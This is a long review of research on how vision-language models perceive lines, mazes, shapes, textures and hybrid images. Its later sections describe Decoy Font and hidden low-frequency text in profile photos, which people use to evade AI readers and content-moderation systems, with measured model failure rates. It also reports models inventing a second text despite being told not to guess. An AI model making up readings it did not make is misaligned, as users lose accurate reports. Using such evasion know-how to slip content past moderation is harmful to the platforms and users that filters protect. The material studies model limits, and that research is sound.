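In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) separated three ways of combining information from distant parts of an image. They tested eleven models on every version of their tasks, and o3 on the main versions.

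In the first task, a model is given an image of an object made of two to six simple shapes, then a second image with extra shapes in it, and must determine whether the same object appears there. The answer is still yes if the object has moved or turned as a whole, but no if one of its parts has shifted separately. When the shapes touched and formed a single object, no model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the shapes were separate, or when the object had not moved, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 12 to 17 points. They were evidently better at checking several separate things than one thing with several parts, which fits a difficulty with seeing wholes. But lack of effort was also a factor. In the version where the object had not moved, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than ten tokens in only 11 of its replies, and all 11 were correct.

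The second task, a scavenger hunt, requires the model to jump between shapes in a grid. Each coloured shape is labelled with the name of another, such as "blue circle". The model starts at a given shape, follows the labels for two, three or four steps, and reports the colour it lands on. The grid has no global form to perceive, and the labels are legible, since the three models that Berman and Deng checked each read 20 out of 20. Even so, only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the 9% expected from guessing. When a model moves to the wrong shape, the next label names a shape that is not in the grid about 30% of the time. A person would notice and go back, but Berman and Deng saw no model do so.

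The third task is to trace a wire from a numbered port to the component at its other end. Berman and Deng put chance at 14.3%, which is right for an image with seven components. But the images had between four and ten components, and averaging chance over that range gives 15.7%. Colour made a large difference to the scores. Nearly every model did best when each wire had its own colour and the model could match the two ends by colour. All models did worst when every wire was the same colour, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in that condition, at 27%.

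Berman and Deng also checked whether the models' errors showed signs of tracing. A model that really follows a wire can lose it at each crossing. On the single-colour images, each additional crossing cut the odds of a correct answer by about 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% for o4-mini and 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crossings had no clear effect on most of the weaker models, which did better mainly when the right component was nearby, as one would expect if they were guessing from position. Berman and Deng conclude that most models cannot trace lines, and that the three best may trace badly or may just have better tricks. The abstract of the conference version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that fail.

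The human comparison is limited to one evaluator, who did only the main version of each task and scored 100%, 100% and 99.5%. The wires in that version came in five colours, so there is no human score for the single-colour images, on which the models did worst.

The scavenger hunt is the clearest evidence that models can fail to carry out steps even when they easily see the parts. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue that such failures explain much of the gap between models and people. They used people's response times to estimate how many mental steps a task takes. When the task was to find the odd one out among six geometric figures, models tended to be less accurate on concepts that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73 across 37 concepts). But models' accuracy also correlated with people's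 accuracy (0.75), so some concepts may simply be hard for both. Better support comes from a counting task, in which models counted overlapping shapes much more accurately when each had its own colour, perhaps because colours let them keep track of the shapes in words.

### Newer models on lines and mazes

Models also make mistakes when the wires don't cross. Hong and colleagues removed the crossings from the wire task, placed coloured dots along each wire, and asked models to list the dots in order. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the sequences completely right, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. In between 40 and 54% of the errors, the model started on the right wire and then jumped to a neighbouring one.

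To study the jumps, they drew a single spiral with eight dots on it and wound it more tightly while keeping its length the same. People's accuracy fell only from 100% on the loosest spirals to 98.6% on the tightest. GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, Gemini 3 Flash from 96.0% to 48.3%, and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from 91.3% to 8.7%. Low resolution does not seem to be the cause, because doubling it did not substantially improve accuracy. The scoring makes the collapse look more complete than it is, since one wrong dot makes the whole sequence count as wrong. If errors on the eight dots were independent, GPT-5.4's 20.3% would mean it got each dot right about 82% of the time.

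So these models can follow a curve as long as nothing similar runs beside it. Part of the problem may start in the vision encoder. As Hong and colleagues added neighbouring lines, a probe on the vector for one dot in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B became worse at predicting the next dot's colour. Reasoning may help by letting models avoid tracing the line. GPT-5.4 used nearly seven times as many reasoning tokens on tight spirals as on loose ones, and tried to reconstruct the rings instead of following the line.

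Petrova, Chen and Soljačić (2026), in *TraversalBench*, tested longer and more tangled paths, many of which cross themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed all the markers along a path in the right order 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 78.2%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 12.8% of the time. Accuracy was fairly stable up to the first crossing and then dropped sharply. Petrova and colleagues therefore doubt that "tunnel vision" is the right description. The better models follow long stretches of a path correctly and lose it where they have to look again to see which way it continues.

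More reasoning had mixed effects here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on a setting that used more than twice as many reasoning tokens. On a set of hard paths, GPT-5.4 Pro got 57.5% right, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Pro answered only 60.4% of the time, but 95.2% of those answers were correct.

The most recent maze results are much better. In one task in *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model is shown a maze with several marked points and has to say which of them can be reached from a target point. On 300 of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 70.67%, GPT-5.6-Sol 33.00%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.67% and GPT-5.5 8.67%. Guessing would give 4.30%. Astra matched people on the easier half of the questions, so it must have got fewer than half of the harder ones right. There is no human score for the harder half.

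Models from the past year can therefore solve mazes that earlier models could not, and any claim that VLMs as a class cannot perceive connectivity is out of date. But Astra's score does not prove that it would pass TopoPerception. Zhou and colleagues objected to mazes with marked points because one open route is enough to show that two points are connected, so a model need not take in the rest of the maze. Scores also depend heavily on a maze's difficulty. On another set of *MindTopo* mazes, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 88.71% and people scored 98.33%.

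Ge and colleagues also sorted the errors of two weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5-241B, by cause. Across eight kinds of still-image question, including the mazes, 47.5% of the failures came from misreading the scene and 33.8% from not following instructions, often because the reply broke off before an answer. Microsoft's *MindTopo reveals VLMs’ spatial reasoning abilities* lists missed walls, openings and crossings as typical misreadings. This suggests that those two models had more trouble with seeing than with reasoning. But the method favours that conclusion, because Ge and colleagues assigned each failure to the first category on a fixed list that could explain it, and misreading comes before prediction and planning errors.

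Another experiment by Ge and colleagues bears on the difference between seeing and carrying out steps. When GPT-5.6-Luna could call an image generator to draw the next state of the maze, its success rate rose from 22.17% to 61.90%. A model can use a drawing to record which corridors it has already followed. Two other models did slightly worse with the same tool, so the benefit seems to depend on how well a model can use the drawings.

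### Vision tests made for patients

All these tasks are new, and few come with good data on people. In 2025, researchers at the University of Auckland instead gave VLMs tests that psychologists had already used on people. Of the 51 tests, 29 came from batteries for assessing patients whose vision may be impaired, and 22 were based on psychology experiments. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now two years old. For 24 tests the researchers used published scores from healthy adults, and for the other 27 they recruited 60 people online.

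Clinicians commonly call a deficit significant if a patient scores more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy people. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests that allowed the comparison, and Gemini on 16. All three had very similar strengths and weaknesses. They named objects at least as well as people did, including from outlines and silhouettes, and they recognised objects from different angles. They did badly at comparing the lengths of lines and the sizes of circles, telling apart overlapping letters or shapes, and matching shapes that were partly hidden.

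People who struggle with such basic judgements usually struggle to recognise objects too. Storrs, one of the researchers, calls exceptions "incredibly rare" in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026). Storrs attributes the models' difficulty partly to training with captions, which seldom describe lines precisely.

The results do not fit a simple division between parts and wholes. The models had trouble with overlapping figures, which require the viewer to work out which edges belong together, but also with the length of a line, which is hardly a global form. It is also uncertain whether their strength was in recognising objects. Most of the tests on which they did well required them to give a name, whereas many of the others involved matching or comparing images, so the kind of answer required may explain some of the difference. Some of the tests also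 had only five trials, too few to measure any one ability precisely.

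## Shape against texture, and whether a prompt can shift the choice

Unlike a maze, a cue-conflict image has small regions that favour one answer and an outline that favours another. The best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50 on this image. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its top prediction was "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence.

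The researchers made 1,280 such pictures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, in sixteen categories from airplane to truck. All four classifiers in the study recognised every one of these photographs on its own. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of the pictures and conflicted in the other 1,200. Ten people, told that no answer was right or wrong, saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category.

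When people chose one of the two categories in the picture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three classifiers between 17.2% and 42.9%. This percentage is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a model sees 100 pictures and names the shape's category for 60, the texture's for 30 and something else for 10. Its shape bias excludes the 10 other answers, so it is 60/90, or 67%. A second model that names the shape for 6 pictures and the texture for 3 also has a shape bias of 67%, though it recognises either one in only 9 pictures. A third names the shape for 60 pictures, the same number as the first, but the texture for only 10, so its shape bias is 86%.

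Answers that match neither cue are common. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a range of ImageNet convolutional networks on the same pictures. When all the usual labels were available, the networks' answers matched the shape 4% of the time on average and the texture 21%, so three quarters matched neither. When the researchers limited the choice to preselected categories, as the standard test does, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either cue rose from 16% to 40%, although the networks and pictures were the same.

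### What the test counts as shape

The comparison between the two cues is not quite fair. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture covers the background as well as the object, and that a "texture" of chairs still contains pieces of chair outline. The buttons that people clicked showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues, the participants agreed poorly on the textures (0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and better on the shapes (0.73). People may have chosen the shape partly because they often couldn't identify the texture.

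Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away much of the texture. It kept 83% after the researchers cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid. So it seems to have relied mostly on medium-sized parts, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape. People kept 98%, 97% and 76% in the same three conditions. A Vision Transformer CLIP encoder, the kind many VLMs use, kept 95%, 96% and 76%.

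CLIP's close match to people is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that CLIP perceives wholes, since the people hardly needed the whole either. They lost only 3% of their accuracy when the nine pieces were out of place, presumably because one piece often shows a head or a wheel. The cue-conflict pictures have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that the categories whose "shape" networks recognised best in those pictures tended to be the ones they recognised from edge drawings, and not the ones they recognised from silhouettes. A high shape bias therefore shows a preference for contours over surfaces, and a contour can be a local detail, like the cat's ear. (The Configural Shape Score, which uses the rearranged animals of *Visual Anagrams*, measures shape ability apart from texture.)

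### Vision-language models and their encoders

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) showed the 1,200 images with conflicting shape and texture to 23 VLMs from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and several versions of LLaVA. In one task, the model picked from sixteen lettered options. In the other, it wrote a short description, and software matched the text to the nearest category.

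Four of the models did not consistently answer with one of the lettered options. The other 19 had shape biases between 47.9% and 73.8%, averaging about 62%, which is far higher than ResNet-50's shape bias and far lower than people's. When the models described the images instead, the average rose slightly to 64%, but accuracy (the share of answers matching either the shape or the texture) fell from 79% to 71% because many descriptions mentioned none of the sixteen categories. Larger language models were not consistently more shape-biased.

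A model can have a higher shape bias than another and still name the shape less often. In these results, InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B had the highest shape bias with lettered options, 73.8%, but an accuracy of 72.25%, so it named the shape in 53% of the pictures. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a lower shape bias, 68.3%, but an accuracy of 89.33%, so it named the shape in 61%.

A comparison by Gavrikov and colleagues gives no sign that adding a language model to a vision encoder generally strengthens the preference for shape. They compared eleven VLMs with their own vision encoders, which they tested alone by matching each image's vector to the sixteen category names. The CLIP encoder that eight of these VLMs share had a shape bias of 59.8% by itself. Five VLMs scored higher than their encoders and six scored lower, with differences from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and an average of almost exactly zero.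 Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. The paper's abstract suggests that VLMs favour shape in a way that a plain vision encoder would not, which is true of encoders like ResNet-50 but is not shown here for the VLMs' own encoders.

The encoder's preference depends on both its design and its training. A ResNet-50 trained on captions, as in CLIP, had a shape bias of only 20.8%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, so captions alone are evidently not enough to produce a strong shape bias. Further training on ImageNet labels reduced the shape bias of CLIP's Vision Transformer from 59.8% to 32.1%. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in vision models trained with language guidance, so the way language is used in training may matter.

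The near-zero average also hides many changes on individual pictures, as the language model moves some answers towards shape and others towards texture. The overlap between each VLM's errors and its encoder's was between 0.51 and 0.79, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Asking for the shape or the texture

Gavrikov and colleagues' neutral prompt asked which option best described the image. They then asked five of the models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image instead. Asking for the shape often changed the answers little, and asking for the texture usually changed them more. Accuracy fell by at most about three points. Synonyms for "shape" and "texture" also shifted the answers, so the effect does not depend on those exact words.

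To look for more effective prompts, the researchers had a second language model write new ones over many rounds, giving it the scores from each round. Across all the prompts, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%. It was 68% with the neutral prompt, so the best prompts moved it about 19 points towards texture and only about 4 towards shape. These shifts may be overestimates, because the search chose prompts by their scores on the test pictures themselves.

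In one round of the search, a prompt that asked LLaVA-NeXT 7B about surface characteristics and patterns lowered its shape bias from 59.4% to 50.9%, and its accuracy from 82.6% to 78.3%. Multiplying shape bias by accuracy gives the share of pictures the model answered by shape, which fell from 49% to 40%. The share it answered by texture rose from 34% to 38%. Only about half of the lost shape answers therefore became texture answers. The other half matched neither cue, so the shape bias alone overstates the switch to texture.

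An operator who wants a content filter to attend to overall form would probably gain little by prompting for it. Models' low scores on the symbol grids in *GestaltBench*, even when prompted for the overall shape, also suggest this. People are hard to steer as well. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, the participants' shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%. Part of the reason may again be that they could not identify some of the textures.

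Editing the image changes shape bias much more than rewording the question does. Heavy random noise raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to 89.5%, and shuffling small squares of the image lowered it to 8.4%. But these edits work by destroying one of the cues, and they reduce accuracy considerably.

### Where the choice happens

LLaVA-NeXT's image vectors do not depend on the prompt. If a new prompt changes the answer from "cat" to "elephant", those vectors must have carried some evidence for both, and the language model must have chosen between them. This reasoning applies only to the pictures whose answer changed, which were at least 9% of them for the LLaVA prompt above. For the rest, the encoder may have kept only one cue, or it may have kept both without the prompt changing which one the language model used.

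Gavrikov and colleagues go further and attribute the bias itself to the language model. They found that three VLMs put nearly all their confidence in a single option out of sixteen. LLaVA-NeXT 7B ranked the shape and the texture as its top two options for only 17.7% of the pictures, which they take as a sign that the model effectively discards the losing cue. That seems too strong, because a random second choice would produce such pairs in about 5.5% of the pictures. The losing cue apparently still affects the ranking.

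Any explanation also has to fit the comparison with the encoders. Plausibly, the encoder largely determines how strong each cue is, the language model usually follows the stronger one, and a prompt can change the answer when the two are close. The pictures clearly matter, since all 19 models named the shape on 161 of them and the texture on 38. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A test could use linear probes to measure the strength of both cues in the encoder's vectors, then check whether prompts mainly change the answers on pictures where the two are nearly equal.

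Preferring shape is also different from preferring coarse content. Gavrikov and colleagues made another 1,200 pictures that combine the low spatial frequencies (coarse content) of one photograph with the high frequencies (fine detail) of another. Counting only answers that matched one of the two photographs, InternVL-Chat 1.1, one of the most shape-biased models, matched the coarse one just 34.5% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which was less shape-biased, matched it 52.4% of the time. Changing the prompt moved these figures by about four percentage points at most. The figures are better for comparing the two models than for judging either against a 50% baseline, because each picture mixed 30% of one photograph's low frequencies with 70% of the other's high ones.

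### Familiar outlines and abstract ones

Every shape in the cue-conflict test belongs to a familiar category, and the model answers by naming one. It could do well by recognising a few features of a cat without registering the overall outline. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a test that doesn't require naming the shape. Their Large Shape and Texture dataset contains pictures with four panels. The model has to find the shape from panel A in B, C or D, where it may have a new orientation, colour or texture, and guessing would be right 33% of the time.

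Software extracts the abstract shapes from photographs. It picks one colour or brightness channel, applies a random threshold, and keeps a connected region that stands out, which might be a cloud, a shadow or a patch of rust. The familiar shapes are outlines of objects such as people, cars and chairs that annotators traced by hand for another dataset. Each test has 500 pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct matches when the shapes were also rotated.

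| Viewer | Abstract, plain colours | Familiar, plain colours | Abstract, textured | Familiar, textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96 | 99 | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 96 | 72 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90 | 95 | 58 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89 | 94 | 63 | 79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 96 | 63 | 79 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 87 | 95 | 61 | 63 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All six models did better on familiar shapes. The advantage reached 19 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the textured tests, where both the shape and its background had random textures. Eppel and colleagues conclude that the models depend on categories and on descriptive features such as "bulky" or "jagged", and have limited access to the shape itself. The models' explanations of their answers fit this conclusion. The models often compared shapes to houses or birds, and sometimes confused two different shapes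 that both looked like a house.

Still, the models can clearly see abstract shapes. When the shapes were white on black and not rotated, the same six models matched between 91% and 100% of them. Adding textures lowered most models' accuracy more than making the shapes abstract did. Part of the difficulty may be separating the shape from the background, which would be easier if the shape resembled a familiar object, such as a chair.

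The familiar shapes were also simpler, as Eppel and colleagues acknowledge, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. People got everything right on both kinds of shape, so their scores don't show whether one kind was harder. Measuring people's response times might help separate the effects of familiarity and simplicity, as might testing abstract shapes as simple as the familiar ones.

Results with three-dimensional objects give the category explanation some support. Nearly all of these objects belong to known categories, although they should be harder to match because rotation hides some parts and lighting changes how the rest look. When orientation, material and background all varied, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 81% of the objects and o4-mini matched 88%, both better than they did with textured abstract shapes. People scored 97%. The models also did worse than people at matching flat textures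 across different shapes and backgrounds, with o4-mini scoring 88%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64% and people 98%.

Eppel and colleagues also tested whether a verbal description contains everything the models use. One model described the shape in each panel separately, and a second model chose a match from the descriptions alone. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, this raised accuracy on textured abstract shapes from 58% to 68% but lowered it on plain-coloured ones from 90% to 84%. The researchers infer that the models' internal representation holds little relevant detail that the descriptions leave out. But there were only two wrong options, both random shapes, so a few words like "long and thin" may often have been enough. The ten-point gain also suggests that Gemini could extract useful information about each shape that it did not use when comparing the panels directly.

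Testing CLIP by itself helps show where the advantage of familiar shapes arises. Comparing CLIP's vectors directly gave 40% on textured abstract shapes and 46% on familiar ones. Eppel and colleagues then trained a small network to extract the shape information from those vectors, leaving CLIP unchanged. The scores rose to 80% and 77%, and the advantage of familiar shapes disappeared. This suggests that CLIP's vectors hold about as much information on abstract outlines as on familiar ones, and that a VLM's preference for nameable shapes could arise later, when the language model processes the vectors. The evidence is only suggestive, because the small network was trained on abstract shapes and was more powerful than a linear probe.

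## Two texts in one image, one sharp and one soft

In July 2026 Mixfont, a company that makes AI tools for designing fonts, released Decoy Font, a typeface meant to keep text from AI readers. Each character combines a thin, crisp outline of one letter with soft grey shading in the shape of another. In Mixfont's best-known sample, the outlines spell "sorry robot" and the shading spells "happy human". Mixfont's founder, Eric Lu, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 an image whose shading reads "sleep early". According to Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI*, both models answered "binge shows", the text in the outlines.

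Such an image has two right answers, like a large H made of small S's. The two texts differ in spatial frequency, which is high in the outlines and low in the shading. Their letters are the same size and in the same places, so the conflict is not between a whole and its parts. A piece cut from Decoy Font still shows one letter from each text, unlike a piece cut from the H, which shows only S's.

### Why distance changes what people see

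The trick is much older than Mixfont. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, described how to combine two pictures so that people see one from nearby and the other from a few metres away. They filter one picture to keep its coarse light and dark, filter the other to keep its fine edges, and add the results:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂).

Here I₁ and I₂ are the two pictures, expressed as amounts of each spatial frequency. The filter G₁ lets through low frequencies, and 1 − G₂ lets through high ones. In one of their examples, G₁ falls to half strength at 16 cycles per image (16 alternations of light and dark across the image), and 1 − G₂ reaches half strength at 48. The gap between these frequencies keeps the pictures distinct. When the filters overlapped, the combined image looked ambiguous from close up.

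Distance matters because the eye's sensitivity depends on cycles per degree of the visual field, not cycles per image. People are most sensitive to about 4 to 6 cycles per degree, according to *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). From half a metre away, a picture 20 centimetres wide spans about 23 degrees, so the limits of 16 and 48 cycles per image are 0.7 and 2.1 cycles per degree. The most sensitive range then falls within the fine picture. From five metres away, the picture spans only 2.3 degrees, and the limits become 7 and 21 cycles per degree. The most sensitive range then falls within the coarse picture, and much of the fine one is too fine to see. Squinting also helps because it blurs the edges.

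Which picture people see in a hybrid also depends on how long they look. Oliva and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named the coarse picture after seeing a hybrid for 30 milliseconds and the fine one after 150, without noticing that there were two. They add that in a well-made hybrid it is almost impossible to switch deliberately to the other picture, because it looks like noise or blends into the one the viewer sees.

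Decoy Font depends less on viewing position, since many people can read both texts from the same seat. Dezeen reports that people usually notice the shading first, but several commenters in ray__'s Hacker News thread, *Decoy Font*, first saw "sorry robot". One commenter saw that text with reading glasses on and "happy human" with them off.

### What people and models read

In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used the font to build a test called DecoyBench. They wrote 300 pairs of English texts and made an image from each pair. The texts averaged about 17 characters, and those in each pair were matched in length and number of words. They gave six models every image at two sizes, 512 by 512 pixels and 64 by 64.

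The models received two prompts. The plain prompt asked for all the text in the image. The guided prompt explained that two texts overlapped, and told the model to read the outlines first, then ignore them and read the shading as if the image were blurred. Both prompts told the model not to guess. The table shows the results with the guided prompt. A text counts as read only if all of it is correct, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

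| Reader | Outlined text, 512 pixels (%) | Shaded text, 512 pixels (%) | Shaded text, 64 pixels (%) | Texts reported per image, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7 | 1.0 | 97.3 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3 | 0.3 | 95.0 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 1.03 |
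| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 1.02 |
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 98.7 | – |

At the larger size, the six models read the shaded text in a combined 6 of 1,800 attempts. With the plain prompt, they read none of the shaded texts but between 80.3% and 98.7% of the outlined ones. At the smaller size, the outlines disappeared and neither people nor models could read the outlined texts. The models read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded texts at that size, depending on the model and the prompt.

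A strict score could hide a lot of partial reading, because one wrong letter makes the whole answer count as wrong. İncidelen and colleagues also measured how similar each answer was to the true text, on a scale from 0 to 1. On shaded texts at the larger size, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest average, 0.320. If missing answers counted as zero, its average when it did offer a second text was about 0.37. Unrelated phrases of the same length also share some letters, so without a score for such phrases it is hard to say how much of the 0.37 came from reading. They found some cases where a model got a few letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones, but more often the second text was unrelated to the real one.

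The guided prompt therefore mostly produced invented texts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reported 1.99 texts per image, up from 1.09, but none of its shaded texts was right, despite the instruction not to guess. The two Claude models nearly always reported only the outlined text, which is also incomplete but less misleading. Adding images with outlines alone would help measure how often a model reports a shaded text when there isn't one.

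It is not surprising that the instruction to imagine a blurred image failed, since in most VLMs a prompt cannot change the image vectors.

The human scores show that people can read both layers, but the 96.3% doesn't show that they can do so at a glance. Participants had unlimited time and could sit as far from the screen as they liked. Moving back makes an image look smaller, so it could help them in the same way that the 64-pixel version helped the models. They also saw the images at both sizes, so anyone who saw the small version first already knew the shaded text. The sample was small too, with ten people in total and two for each fifth of the images.

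### Some models do better with a hint

The models did better in informal tests on Hacker News. One user asked GPT, Claude and Gemini to read a sample, and all three gave the outlined text. When the user mentioned a second, hidden text, GPT-5.6 read it, Gemini read part of it and Claude read none. Another user reported that GPT-5.5 read "day dream" behind the outlined "pay bills" when told to look closely.

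In some of these successes, the model may not have actually read the text. The samples were Mixfont's own, and one reply from GPT-5.6 Sol named Mixfont and its font, so the model may have looked them up or found the name in the screenshot. Gemini read "day dream" as "day dreams", which puts six letters into five spaces, and then explained in detail how each outlined letter turned into a shaded one. But a web search can't explain how GPT, after a hint, found the blurred word in a new image made by another user.

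DecoyBench did not include Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in that series, and its models answered through a bare interface, whereas a chatbot with image-editing tools might shrink or blur the picture before answering. The fair conclusion is that the six models in DecoyBench almost never read the shading, and that some stronger systems sometimes can once a user tells them it is there, which a user can do only if they already know about the second text.

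### Interference or size

The 64-pixel result may mean that models can recognise soft letters but fail to read them when sharp ones are also present. İncidelen and colleagues write cautiously that models "may prioritize" the high frequencies when both are present. Their caution is justified, because shrinking an image does more than remove the outlines. A soft edge that spreads over 40 pixels in the large image takes up 5 in the small one, so the shading becomes crisper relative to the pixels and patches. The small image also has a sixty-fourth of the area, which means far fewer patches unless the software enlarges it again.

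İncidelen and colleagues never showed the models either layer alone. If a model could read the shading at 512 pixels without the outlines, the outlines would be the cause of the failure, and if it still could not, the cause would be the size or softness of the letters. There is some reason to expect that size or softness also matters, since *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that most models were less sensitive than people to low frequencies.

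The best evidence on this point comes from *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a working content-moderation system. Users had embedded web addresses, contact details or slogans in the pictures' broad patterns of light and dark. Six people scored 98.6 out of 100 for similarity to the true text, while GPT-6 Astra scored 8.33 and the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.50.

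Peng and colleagues then changed one thing at a time when testing Qwen3.5-9B. Blurring the pictures without changing the number of image vectors raised its score from 26.4 to 39.3. Cutting the number of vectors to 64 gave only 29.2, but doing both, with a stronger blur, gave 67.0. Changing the contrast helped much less. So fine detail interferes with reading coarse letters, at least in this model, though the number of vectors may matter too. The two effects are hard to separate completely because shrinking a picture to fit 64 vectors also removes some of its fine detail.

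Linear probes suggest that much of the loss happens early, in the encoder. Probes on the encoder's vectors detected whether a picture contained hidden text almost perfectly (0.956 to 0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They were much worse at identifying the character, reaching 0.718 for Chinese characters and 0.612 for Latin letters. Those probes used the average over the whole picture, and they improved when Peng and colleagues restricted them to the region with the text. A model with vectors like these might well detect the text but guess what it says, as the Gemini models did with Decoy Font.

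One possible reason for the interference is that artificial networks use too wide a range of spatial frequencies. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies people and image classifiers rely on to recognise objects. The classifiers' band was more than twice as wide as people's. A wider band exposes a viewer to clutter that a narrower one would exclude. But this result is for classifiers, and nobody has shown that it explains why VLMs fail on text.

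### Photographs give a more mixed result

VLMs do not always prefer sharp detail. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, made hybrids from photographs of everyday objects. People and models chose one of sixteen names for each hybrid. Among answers that matched either object, people chose the coarse one 79.5% of the time, and no model exceeded 61.0%. InternVL3.5-8B chose the coarse object 60.4% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%.

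Prompting also had some effect with these photographs. With the best prompts the researchers found, Gemma-4-12B chose the coarse object 56.5% of the time when asked for it, and the fine object 66.7% of the time when asked for that. This control is weak, but much better than the near-total failure on Decoy Font.

The tasks differ in ways that could explain the gap. A vague impression of a coarse object may be enough to pick it from a list of sixteen, but transcribing a text requires every letter. The coarse photographs also kept a fairly broad band, everything below 15% of the highest frequency, and a different cutoff would presumably have changed the results. The outlines in Decoy Font are also clean, legible text, which models have learned to transcribe. All five VLMs in Wang and colleagues' experiment missed the insults filled with compliments, which suggests that readable characters are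 unusually likely to keep models from noticing other content in an image.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

An earlier paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight: Evaluating Abstract Shape Recognition in Vision-Language Models* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024), found a similar failure without any competing text. The researchers gave an image generator a black-and-white shape and a description of a scene, such as a medieval village or an ocean, and the generator arranged the elements of the scene to form the shape. The resulting collection, IllusionBench, has about 32,500 images in three sets: everyday objects, company logos, and icons in six broad categories. (Fu and colleagues' study of VLMs and their encoders is a different paper with the same main title.)

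Hemmat and colleagues checked that people could make out the shapes, and 60 annotators named between 95.6% and 97.2% of them correctly. The annotators had seen worked examples, so the researchers warn against comparing human and model scores directly. Most of the fourteen VLMs named between 10% and 30% of the shapes, although the test used only shapes that the model could recognise in plain black and white. Guessing among the six categories of icon would give 17%. Nearly all the models named the scene more often than the shape. A model could get credit for both, so naming the scene did not lower its score for shapes. Showing a model a few solved examples did not help much.

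Hemmat and colleagues also tested CLIP. They trained a linear probe on its vectors for five kinds of scene and tested the probe on six others. It correctly named 22.36% of the everyday objects, compared with about 6% for guessing. Retraining all of CLIP on the same images raised this to 73.00%. The architecture can evidently represent such shapes, but ordinary training on captions had left little information about them in a form a simple classifier could use. Eppel and colleagues extracted far more from CLIP when abstract shapes had clear boundaries, so the difficulty seems to be with shapes that emerge from a detailed scene.

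The models in that study are old, but there is little sign that newer ones have closed the gap. Animals hidden in scenes were among the hardest images for the models in *GestaltBench*, though that test gave no list of options, so its scores are not evidence of a decline. GPT-6 Astra, which solved most of the reachability mazes in *MindTopo*, had the lowest score of the models Peng and colleagues tested.

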